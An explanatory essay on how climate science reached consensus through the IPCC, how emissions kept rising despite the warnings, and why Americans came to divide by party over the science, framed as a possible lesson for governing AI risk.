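# Climate change as a case where scientific consensus did not bring timely action, and what it suggests for AI risk

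## How far did action on climate change lag behind the science?

Nearly all climate scientists agree that human activity, chiefly burning coal, oil and gas, causes most of the Earth's recent warming. Governments have received warnings about this since the late 1980s. They have signed several treaties in response, but the world emits far more greenhouse gas now than it did then. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers warn that AI could cause catastrophic harm and want governments to act before it happens.

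### How carbon dioxide warms the planet

Sunlight heats the Earth's surface, which gives off that heat as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases, above all carbon dioxide (CO2), methane and nitrous oxide, let most sunlight through but absorb part of the outgoing infrared and send some of it back down. When people add more of these gases, the planet loses less heat than it receives, and it warms until the two are in balance again. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) found that this imbalance has more than doubled compared with 1976–1995. It put the 2025 CO2 concentration at 425.6 parts per million; before industrialisation it was about 280.

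The same team works out how much of the observed warming is due to humans. Between 2016 and 2025 the planet was on average 1.26°C warmer than in 1850–1900, and human activity accounts for 1.24°C of that. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is growing by 0.27°C a decade.

Methane breaks down in the air within about a decade, whereas oceans and plants absorb roughly half of the CO2 people emit and much of the rest stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Warming therefore depends more on the total CO2 emitted since industrialisation than on emissions in any particular year. If the world halved its emissions tomorrow, both that total and the temperature would still rise, but more slowly. The temperature stops rising at around the time net CO2 emissions reach zero. So scientists can calculate a carbon budget for any temperature limit, which is the amount of CO2 people can still emit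 before warming reaches that limit.

### Warnings and policy since 1988

| Years | What scientists concluded | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | NASA's James Hansen tells the US Senate that human-caused warming has begun | Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research |
| 1990–1992 | The IPCC projects substantial warming if emissions continue | Countries adopt the UN climate treaty (UNFCCC), with no binding cuts |
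| 1995–1997 | The IPCC finds a human influence on the climate | Rich countries accept binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol |
| 2001 | The IPCC attributes most recent warming to greenhouse gases | US President George W. Bush rejects the Kyoto Protocol |
| 2007–2009 | The IPCC repeats that attribution with more confidence | The Copenhagen summit ends without a binding treaty |
| 2013–2015 | The IPCC ties warming to cumulative CO2 | In the Paris Agreement, countries aim for well below 2°C and pursue 1.5°C, through pledges they set themselves |
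| 2018–2020 | The IPCC concludes that 1.5°C requires net-zero CO2 by about 2050 | The United States leaves the Paris Agreement (and rejoins in 2021) |
| 2021–2022 | The IPCC calls human influence unequivocal | The US Congress passes large clean-energy subsidies |
| 2026 | The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concludes that the world can no longer hold 1.5°C without overshoot | The United States leaves the Paris Agreement again and rescinds the finding behind its climate regulations |

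The right-hand column shows that diplomats responded fairly quickly. UN agencies founded the IPCC within months of Hansen's testimony, and countries had a treaty four years later. The lag shows up in emissions instead.

### The emissions record

Each year UNEP compares the world's emissions with the path that the agreed temperature limits would require. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2026* put emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, give or take 5.5 billion. (CO2-equivalent counts each tonne of another gas as the amount of CO2 that would have a comparable warming effect, usually over a century.) Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Compounding those rates gives a 2025 total more than 50% higher than in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report.

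The 2025 figure was very slightly below that for 2024. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist and UNEP lead author, warned against treating this as a turning point, because fossil CO2 emissions kept rising and the overall drop came from land use, where estimates are highly uncertain and swing from year to year. The climate publication Carbon Brief, in *UNEP: Opportunity has ‘been lost’* (2026), put the rise in fossil emissions at 0.4–1.1%.

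Official national figures for emissions are considerably lower than UNEP's, largely because governments subtract much of the carbon that growing forests absorb on managed land. For 2023, Forster and colleagues calculated emissions of 45.7 billion tonnes from national inventories and 56.3 billion using the IPCC's method.

UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. For years, the most ambitious goal of the Paris Agreement was to hold warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited overshoot", meaning that the temperature would exceed the limit by less than 0.1°C and only temporarily. In early September 2026 the UN conceded that warming would pass 1.5°C, which Borenstein (2026), writing for the Associated Press, called a "strategic retreat". UNEP gave up on limited overshoot as well in its October report. In the best path it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C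 around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success. That path would also require removing some 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air over the century, and UNEP is unsure that this can be done.

To get onto that path, the world would have to cut emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 2025. Countries' current pledges, if carried out in full, would cut them by 5–8% and 11–15%. The shortfall in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes a year. It would have been 25 billion against the old 1.5°C path, but Rogelj said the number shrank because the benchmark got worse, since earlier delay had put the better pathways out of reach. Anne Olhoff, who directs the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre and worked on the report, said, "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions and now we're facing the consequences" (quoted in Shah 2026, *Five Facts You Need To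 Know*).

### What a year of delay costs

Because warming follows accumulated CO2, waiting has a price that simple arithmetic can show. Let B be the remaining carbon budget and E the world's yearly CO2 emissions. Suppose emissions fall in a straight line from E to zero over T years. On a graph the total emitted is a triangle with height E and base T, so it equals ET/2. Setting that equal to B gives

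T = 2B/E.

Now suppose that emissions stay flat for one year before the decline starts. That year uses up E of the budget, and the phase-out that follows can last only

2(B − E)/E = 2B/E − 2 years.

Each year of waiting thus shortens the time available for the phase-out by two years. Since the phase-out also starts a year later, the deadline for reaching zero moves only one year earlier.

For the 1.5°C limit, the news outlet Health Policy Watch reported a UN estimate that 130 billion tonnes of CO2 could still be emitted from the start of 2026, with emissions at roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. The formula gives a phase-out of T = 6.5 years, so the world's net CO2 emissions, including those from power stations, cars, ships and steelworks, would have to reach zero by the middle of 2032. If emissions stayed flat for one more year, the phase-out could last only 4.5 years, ending by the middle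 of 2031.

Estimates of the budget vary. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gave 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and also gave budgets for two higher limits. The last two columns below apply the formula to those budgets, with E at about 42 billion tonnes.

| Limit | Remaining budget (billion tonnes of CO2) | Years until used up at present emissions | Straight-line phase-out starting in 2026 | Phase-out after ten more flat years |
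|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 170 | 4 | 8 years | None possible |
| 1.7°C | 525 | 12 | 25 years | 5 years |
| 2°C | 1,055 | 25 | 50 years | 30 years |

This illustration is simplified, since real emissions do not fall in straight lines, other gases matter too, and removing CO2 from the air would extend the budget. But UNEP's detailed modelling shows the same effect of delay. If cuts had begun in 2019, an average reduction of 5.0% a year would have met the old benchmark for 1.5°C. The world now needs cuts of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, and the peak temperature would still be higher than if cuts had begun in 2019.

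The arithmetic also helps define "timely", a word often left vague in this debate. A reasonable definition is that action is timely if it starts early enough to keep warming within the limit governments have agreed, at a pace their economies can manage. What pace is manageable is a matter of judgment. UNEP's modellers excluded pathways in which solar, wind, nuclear power or carbon storage would have to grow faster in the near term than current trends and planned projects allow. A cruder standard for a manageable pace is 30 years, about the working life of a power plant.

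Cutting CO2 emissions steadily from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero over 30 years would emit 630 billion tonnes. The CSIRO budget for 1.5°C is 460 billion tonnes less than that, a gap of about eleven years of emissions at the present rate. So to stay within 1.5°C, a 30-year phase-out had to start by about 2015, the year countries wrote that limit into the Paris Agreement. This estimate treats emissions over the past decade as flat, which is nearly right because Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025) put average growth in total CO2 at 0.3% a year. A 20-year phase-out, if manageable, could have started as late as about 2020. For 2°C, a 30-year phase-out could start as late as 2036. Action on 1.5°C was therefore late on either assumption, but action on 2°C can still be timely, though the Paris Agreement's goal is "well below" 2°C, which leaves a much thinner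 margin.

### Did climate policy fail?

Governments failed to meet the 1.5°C goal. But it is too strong to say that climate policy in general has failed, because the world is on a noticeably better course than it was when countries negotiated the Paris Agreement.

Projected warming has fallen since the Paris Agreement. When the agreement was reached, the world was heading for around 4°C, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and it is now heading for about 2.8°C. Projections that assume countries keep their promises have fallen too. Scoop's *UN emissions report* recorded in 2019 that UNEP expected 3.2°C even if every country met its Paris commitments. By 2025 the corresponding range was 2.3–2.5°C, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*, from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency.

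Some of this improvement comes from a change of method. UNEP's current-policy projection dropped from 3.1°C in its 2024 report to 2.8°C in its 2025 report, and the new method accounts for 0.1°C of that. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reported that UNEP attributed the remaining 0.2°C to updated national plans and new measures to carry them out. Projections for 2100 also rest on guesses about decades of future policy, so a fall from 4°C to 2.8°C is much less certain than a fall in measured emissions.

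Measured emissions have at least grown more slowly since 2015. If they had gone on growing at 1.7% a year, the total in 2025 would have been close to 64 billion tonnes instead of 58.4 billion. The difference, some 5 to 6 billion tonnes a year, is about a third of the gap that UNEP says remains for 2035. Policy does not account for all of the difference. Solar and wind power have spread faster since the Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. UNEP does find evidence that climate policies reduce emissions in their own right, and policy also helped solar power spread, since public subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere built much of the early market for solar panels.

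A growing number of countries have also shown that emissions can fall without a recession. Over the past decade, 35 countries, including the United States and the members of the European Union, cut their fossil CO2 while their economies grew, twice as many as in the decade before, according to LMU Munich's *Global CO2 emissions reach record high in 2025* (2025). But their cuts were small compared with the growth elsewhere. UNEP, which counts all greenhouse gases, found that 63 countries reduced their yearly emissions over the decade by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

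The most recent figures are also mixed. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projected that fossil CO2 emissions would fall by 0.4% that year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two thirds of the growth in energy demand, a real change in the energy system. But the conflict in Iran also cut oil use, probably only briefly, and the researchers judged that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline in emissions.

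The gains are also not secure. In UNEP's most optimistic scenario, countries meet all their pledges and long-term net-zero targets, and warming stays within 2.1°C. That projection got worse between the 2025 and 2026 reports, mainly because the United States rolled back its climate policy, according to Rogelj.

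## How did the IPCC build near-unanimous agreement?

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors assess published studies, and its members, which are states rather than individual scientists, approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The governments that approved these warnings also let emissions grow. This design was unusual for a scientific body in 1988, and some researchers now want to copy it for AI.

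### Why governments wanted their own panel

In 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. They concluded that the first half of the 21st century could bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), had just steered governments to a first treaty on the ozone layer and wanted one on the climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging action. UNEP and two partner organisations also set up a six-member advisory group, but it had almost no money and reported to no government.

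Tolba's letter divided the US government. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces the IPCC to a compromise among American agencies. The Reagan White House thought the evidence inconclusive and the likely policies expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a treaty, but wanted governments to help settle the science first. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. An intergovernmental assessment suited all of them because it would involve officials, give the White House more time, and make a treaty easier to reach later if many countries had taken part.

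Spencer Weart, in a history published by the American Institute of Physics, gives the administration a more hostile motive. In his account, conservatives feared what independent scientists might demand. The new panel could publish only what every participating government accepted, and Weart thinks the designers of that rule meant it as a "recipe for paralysis". Some officials may well have hoped for that, but it cannot have been the aim of the whole US government, since two of the agencies behind the compromise wanted a treaty.

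The United States was not alone in wanting governments involved. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* recounts that Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, argued that many developing countries did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers. If the White House did want government involvement to slow action, the plan worked badly. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the UNFCCC, told Agrawala that many officials had learned about the problem through the panel because it was intergovernmental, and that this made them more willing to negotiate. Oppenheimer's *How the IPCC Got Started* attributes the panel's existence partly to a miscalculation by the Reagan administration.

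### From nominations to an approved summary

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and the ways to limit it. Each produces a report of its own in every assessment. IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out the procedure:

1. Experts draft an outline, and the member governments agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's bureau, a small group of elected scientists, chooses among them, aiming for a mix of disciplines, regions and experience. It can also consider experts whom nobody nominated.
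3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it. Experts put themselves forward as reviewers.
4. The authors write a second draft and a summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
5. Governments comment on the final summary and then send delegates to a meeting, where they approve it line by line with the authors in the room.

More than 700 selected authors worked on the IPCC's sixth assessment (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*). The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 review comments on it, 78,007 of them on the physical science report. Authors must give a written answer to each comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the answers. Errors still get through, such as the false claim in the 2007 report on impacts that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

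Governments approve only the summary line by line. They accept the chapters behind it as a whole, without editing them, and the authors attend the session to make sure any change to the summary agrees with those chapters, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet on approval. Delegates can therefore weaken or delete a sentence more easily than they can insert a false one. At the session for the latest synthesis report, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The omission did not reflect any doubt among the authors.

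Government approval tends to make the summaries cautious, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to dispute it later. Buck and colleagues observe that delegates at UNFCCC negotiations do not usually question the IPCC's account of the science. Scientists working alone would have been unlikely to secure this acceptance.

### The scale of likelihood

The first two assessments gave ranges for many quantities without stating how probable it was that the true value lay inside them. Authors of the third received common guidance on uncertainty, and the IPCC has since refined it. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, defined the terms as follows:

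| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" means only a chance of at least about two in three. The percentages describe how probable a finding is, given the statistics, the models and the authors' judgment, not what share of scientists agree with it.

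Authors use a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, when they cannot calculate a probability. It combines the strength of the evidence with the degree of agreement among studies. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding without a qualifier. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it, and suggested that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them.

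Some researchers think this language understates how certain the science is. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,191 of these terms in the 2013 physical science report and called the tone "remarkably conservative". The average confidence was medium, and the most certain categories made up at most 8% of the terms in any part of the report. But the count leaves out findings stated as plain facts, and much of the report covers difficult details such as regional rainfall, where medium confidence may be the right level.

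### How the attribution statement changed

To find out what has caused the warming, scientists use the fact that different causes leave different patterns. A brighter sun would warm the atmosphere at all heights. Extra CO2 warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere above it. In a common version of the method, researchers take the observed pattern of temperature change over space and time, y, and fit it with patterns that climate models simulate for each cause:

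y = aG + bS + cN + e.

Here G is the simulated response to greenhouse gases, S the response to other human influences such as sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight, and N the response to the sun and volcanoes. e is the variation the climate produces by itself. If the plausible range for a excludes zero, the researchers have detected the effect of greenhouse gases. If that range also includes 1, the models have simulated an effect of about the right size, and the researchers can estimate how much of the warming greenhouse gases caused.

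*IPCC* (McSweeney, 2021), a Carbon Brief article, presents the statements from all six assessments side by side. The table below pairs each statement with the evidence available at the time.

| Year | Conclusion | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Humans can warm the planet, but the warming so far could be largely natural | Measurements of rising greenhouse gases; little observational evidence of a human effect on temperature |
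| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | Simulations that included sulphate particles; studies comparing simulated and observed patterns |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases *likely* caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Pattern studies with several models; simulations with natural causes alone could not reproduce the recent warming |
| 2007 | The same, now *very likely* | Longer records, many more models, and a human signal in ocean heat, sea ice and the temperatures of individual continents |
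| 2013 | Human influence was *extremely likely* the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | More years of data, newer models, and stronger signs in the water cycle, snow and sea level |
| 2021 | "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | Further warming, new simulations and better records of past climates |

By 1990 the planet had warmed by 0.3–0.6°C in a century, about as much as the climate might vary naturally, and the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* predicted that unequivocal detection of human influence would take a decade or more. By 2001 scientists could double the models' estimates of natural variability and still find a human influence, according to the IPCC's *The Basis from which We Begin* (2007). One remaining objection was that temperatures measured at different heights in the atmosphere did not fit the models. The IPCC's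 *Understanding and Attributing Climate Change* (2007) reported that researchers had largely resolved this discrepancy.

The 2021 sentence makes a different claim from the statements of 2001 to 2013, which were about what caused most of the warming. The word "unequivocal" applies to the claim that humans have warmed the planet, without specifying by how much. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) gave a best estimate of 1.07°C of human-caused warming by 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8–1.3°C. That best estimate accounts for practically all of the observed warming.

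Luxembourg proposed the word "unequivocal" at the approval session, and several European and Caribbean countries supported it. Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it. Saudi Arabia eventually accepted a compromise with a small editorial change, so all the governments present agreed to the sentence.

### The dispute over "discernible"

Governments had fought much harder over the 1995 sentence on human influence. About 100 government representatives met in Madrid that November to approve the summary. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the loudest opponent was Mohammad Al-Sabban, a Saudi petroleum ministry official. Benjamin Santer, an American climate scientist and the lead author of the chapter on attribution, defended the evidence. The draft had called the human influence "appreciable", and delegates finally settled on "discernible".

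After the meeting Santer revised the chapter. When the full report came out in 1996, the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, attacked the revisions in the Wall Street Journal. *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz, 1996) quoted sentences that were in the version governments accepted but not in the published one. According to Edwards and Schneider in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, Seitz argued that the cuts removed hints of scientists' scepticism and that peer review had been corrupted.

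Santer and 40 other scientists replied in the same newspaper that Seitz had misunderstood how the IPCC worked (Santer, 1996). Santer told Physics Today that he was responsible for the changes, and that they had broken no rules and had not altered the chapter's tone or content. The changes responded to comments from reviewers and governments, and the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

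The timing did make the revisions look suspicious, and the IPCC's procedures were then vague about how authors should finish a chapter after governments had accepted it. For its next assessment, the IPCC added review editors, who check that authors deal properly with comments. Seitz's side lost the scientific argument, and later research has consistently supported the 1995 sentence, as the IPCC (2007) noted in its history of the assessments.

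### Counting the papers

An IPCC report represents the judgment of its authors and reviewers, so a sceptic could still ask whether other climate scientists agree. Several researchers have tried to find out by counting published papers.

In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts published between 1993 and 2003 that matched the phrase "global climate change". Three quarters accepted, explicitly or by implication, that humans were causing warming, and none rejected this. The other quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

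*Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (John Cook and colleagues, 2013) used a much larger set of 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. At least two volunteers rated each abstract. Of all the abstracts, 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. Among those that took a position, 97.1% endorsed human-caused warming. This is the source of the "97%" that campaigners later used to try to persuade the public.

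Critics objected that Cook's team had reached 97% by leaving out the two thirds of abstracts that took no position. The team replied that scientists rarely use an abstract to restate what their field already accepts. It had also tested this by asking the papers' authors to rate their own work, based on the full paper. About 1,200 authors rated 2,142 papers, and the share with no position fell to 35.5%. Of the papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming. Only about one in seven invited authors responded, so the sample may not be representative, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists who took no position in their abstracts were hiding disagreement.

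David Legates and colleagues (2013) raised a better objection in *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'*. By their reading, only 41 of the abstracts stated that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950. The other endorsements were vaguer or only implied. The 97% figure is therefore good evidence that researchers accept human-caused warming, but weak evidence for the claim that humans caused most of it. The evidence for that claim comes from the attribution studies that the IPCC assessed.

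Mark Lynas and colleagues updated the count in *Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature* (2021). They drew a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four sceptical ones. If papers with no position are excluded, as Cook's team had done, the endorsement rate is still about 99.5%. They then searched all 88,125 papers for terms that sceptical papers tend to use, and found 28 sceptical papers.

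### What scientists had not agreed on

Scientists agreed on the cause of warming but not on how much to expect. They measure this with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if CO2 in the air doubles. In 1979, a US panel estimated it at between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC repeated that range in 1990, 1995 and 2001, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, and went back to 1.5°C in 2013. It didn't narrow the likely range to 2.5–4°C until 2021, when its best estimate was 3°C. So for more than 30 years, scientists could not tell whether the same emissions would cause moderate warming or up to three times as much.

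Estimates of damage were even less certain, partly because they depend on how much weight to give people not yet born. In a 2006 review for the UK government, the British economist Nicholas Stern discounted future losses by about 1.4% a year. The American economist William Nordhaus criticised that choice and preferred a rate closer to the returns on investments. At 1.4%, preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now justifies spending about $250 today, compared with about $20 at 4%. Both economists accepted the IPCC's findings on the cause of warming.

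Climate science also could not determine who should pay. Rich countries had emitted most of the CO2 already in the air, but poorer ones would account for most of the growth in emissions. People who wanted emissions cut could still disagree about carbon taxes, subsidies, regulation and nuclear power. Choosing a temperature limit is also partly a moral decision. Agrawala argued that calling a given amount of warming "tolerable" or "dangerous" is a value judgment that scientists were not qualified to make on society's behalf.

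### Can expert agreement settle a political dispute?

The political scientist Peter Haas offered the best-known account of how experts might shape policy. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) describes networks of professionals with recognised expertise on a problem. Members of such an epistemic community share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Governments turn to these experts when they face a technical problem they do not understand. The experts then define what the problem is and which solutions make sense, and some take posts inside governments and international agencies, where their views become official policy.

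Haas did not think the IPCC fitted this description well. He argued in *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004) that governments had designed it to keep control of the science, for instance by helping to choose who took part. Skodvin reports that Haas and a co-author believed science can have more influence the more independent it is of policy. Haas also pointed to the IPCC's early years, when the United States chaired the working group on policy responses and reportedly used that position to argue that nothing more was urgent. The IPCC's members also lack a shared policy goal. Its reports are supposed to inform policy without recommending any, and the governments that approve them want very different things.

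The panel's history supports only part of this argument. The scientists at Villach and on the six-member advisory group were far more independent than the IPCC, and governments found them easy to ignore. Independence may help experts speak plainly, but governments listened to the IPCC because they were officially involved in it. Their involvement also meant that the IPCC could take a united position only on matters on which nearly 200 governments could agree, which did not include how to respond to climate change.

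Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, doubted that better science would help much. *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) argued that nature is complicated enough to supply respectable facts to every side. An ecologist and an economist studying the same problem will measure different things, and each may be right. People whose real disagreement is about values can then choose the facts that suit them and call for more research on the rest. The research answers some questions but raises others, and meanwhile nobody has to defend their values openly. Sarewitz concluded that politicians should argue about values first, then use science to pursue the goals they choose.

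More research settled the cause of warming, and even governments that sell oil signed the result, so Sarewitz's argument does not hold up well on that question. The argument fits the surrounding questions much better. The Reagan administration backed an assessment partly to put off a decision, and a government that wanted to wait in 2013 could still point to the wide range for climate sensitivity. The same range could have justified acting sooner, because it included outcomes far worse than the best estimate. Which response was right depended on how much risk people were willing to accept, and a narrower range would not have settled that.

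## Why did Americans come to divide by party over climate science?

Governments as different as Saudi Arabia's and Luxembourg's have approved IPCC statements that humans are warming the planet, but American voters are divided on the question by party. Nine in ten Democrats now blame human activity for rising temperatures, while fewer than three in ten Republicans do. In 1990, supporters of the two parties hardly differed in their concern about warming. They moved apart while the evidence was getting stronger, so the state of the science cannot explain the division.

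### How the gap grew

Environmental protection once had broad support from both American parties. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, notes that the Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 unanimously and that Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed them. In 1990 the House passed further amendments by 401 to 25. One of the sponsors was Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who later called global warming a hoax and, in 2015, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to mock the idea.

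In 1990 voters were no more divided by party over the environment than Congress was. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. Democrats, independents and Republicans gave virtually the same answers in 1990. Guber also combined each person's six answers into a worry score from 0 to 18. Among people of the same age, education, income, race and sex, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010. By 2010 the parties were further apart on global warming than on terrorism, health care, the economy or any other national problem in Gallup's survey.

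Gallup also asks whether the effects of global warming have already begun. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, analysed ten of its annual polls, each with just over 1,000 adults. In 2001, 67% of liberals and 49% of conservatives said the effects had begun, a gap of 18 points. By 2010 the figures were 74% and 30%, a gap of 44 points. The divergence remained after they allowed for education, income, religion and sympathy with the environmental movement. It also appeared in answers about the cause of warming and how worried people were.

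The table below gives the figures by party. Those for 1998 come from Guber, those for 2001–2010 from McCright and Dunlap, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Democrats who say the effects have begun | Republicans who say so | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 |
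| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

Only about a third of each sample belongs to each party, so the gap in any one year could be off by around eight points, which is far too little to explain the trend.

The parties' views changed at different times. Between 1998 and 2007, belief rose by 24 points among Democrats and hardly changed among Republicans. Over the next three years, it fell by 17 points among Republicans and ended at its 2007 level among Democrats. By 2026 it had risen again among Democrats but was almost the same as in 2010 among Republicans. Democrats therefore account for about two thirds of the growth in the gap between the parties on this question. The rise among Democrats is fairly easy to explain, because scientists had become more certain and the planet had warmed further. The lack of a similar rise among Republicans needs more explanation.

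Republicans' views on the cause of warming changed more than Democrats' did. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that pollution from human activities was the main cause. In March 2026, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said so.

Other pollsters find a similar partisan gap, although their totals differ. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans blame human activity, counting independents who lean towards a party. Among all adults the share was 48%, compared with 64% in Gallup's poll the same month. Wording probably explains much of that difference. Gallup's question, reproduced in NCSE's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (2026), offers only two causes, human and natural, whereas Pew's respondents could also answer that there is no solid evidence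 of warming or that they were not sure. The partisan gap in Pew's surveys has been at least 46 points every year since 2016. Views differ by age among Republicans, though not among Democrats. About four in ten Republicans under 30 blame human activity, compared with 8% of those aged 65 or over.

All these polls question different people each time, so they can't show how much of the gap came from people changing their minds about the climate and how much from people changing parties. A Republican who accepted the science might have become a Democrat, and a sceptical Democrat might have become a Republican. McCright and Dunlap cite research suggesting that much of the wider polarization in American opinion came about this way, as voters matched their party to their views. The national totals are consistent with that, since 61% of Americans blamed humans for warming in 2001 and 64% do now. But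 the share fell to 50% in 2010, and people switching parties cannot lower a national total, so some Americans must have changed their minds, at least for a while.

### Organised doubt

One explanation is that companies and conservative organisations deliberately misled the public, and there is plenty of evidence that they tried. McCright and Dunlap trace the campaign to the early 1990s, when conservative foundations and think tanks came to see environmental treaties as a threat to free markets. These groups, with support from oil and coal companies, promoted a few scientists who rejected the mainstream view. *The Organisation of Denial* (Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman, 2008) examined 141 books that questioned the seriousness of environmental problems and linked 92% of them to conservative think tanks.

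At least one of the companies had accurate forecasts of global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test, and on average they predicted warming of 0.20°C a decade. The company's scientists had also correctly rejected the idea that an ice age was coming. In public, ExxonMobil stressed uncertainty, and in 2000 it ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science".

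Republican strategists also saw that doubt was useful. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republican candidates to make the lack of scientific certainty a main theme, warning that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to believe the science was settled.

Journalists helped spread the message without necessarily agreeing with it. American reporters commonly showed their neutrality by quoting both sides of a dispute, which gave a few dissenting scientists about as much space as the rest of the field. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming.

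It is harder to show that any of this divided voters by party. Newspaper stories that gave "both sides" would have made readers of either party less sure about the science, yet Democrats became more convinced. The timing also fits poorly. The campaign was well under way by 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, but Republicans and Democrats gave Gallup the same answers a year later. According to McCright and Dunlap, many fossil fuel companies, with ExxonMobil the major exception, stopped attacking climate science after Kyoto. Maxwell Boykoff's follow-up study, *Flogging a Dead Norm?* (2007), found that major American newspapers had largely stopped giving both sides by 2005 and 2006. Republican belief fell most steeply after that.

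The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula have argued from such evidence that the usual account overstates industry's influence. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, an exchange on who was to blame for climate denial, they wrote that there is "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation reached or influenced the public much directly. George Marshall, founder of the British charity Climate Outreach, replied that oil companies and think tanks had filled a gap with their arguments before anyone else did. He added that a confident performer with a good story will persuade more people than a nervous scientist full of caveats.

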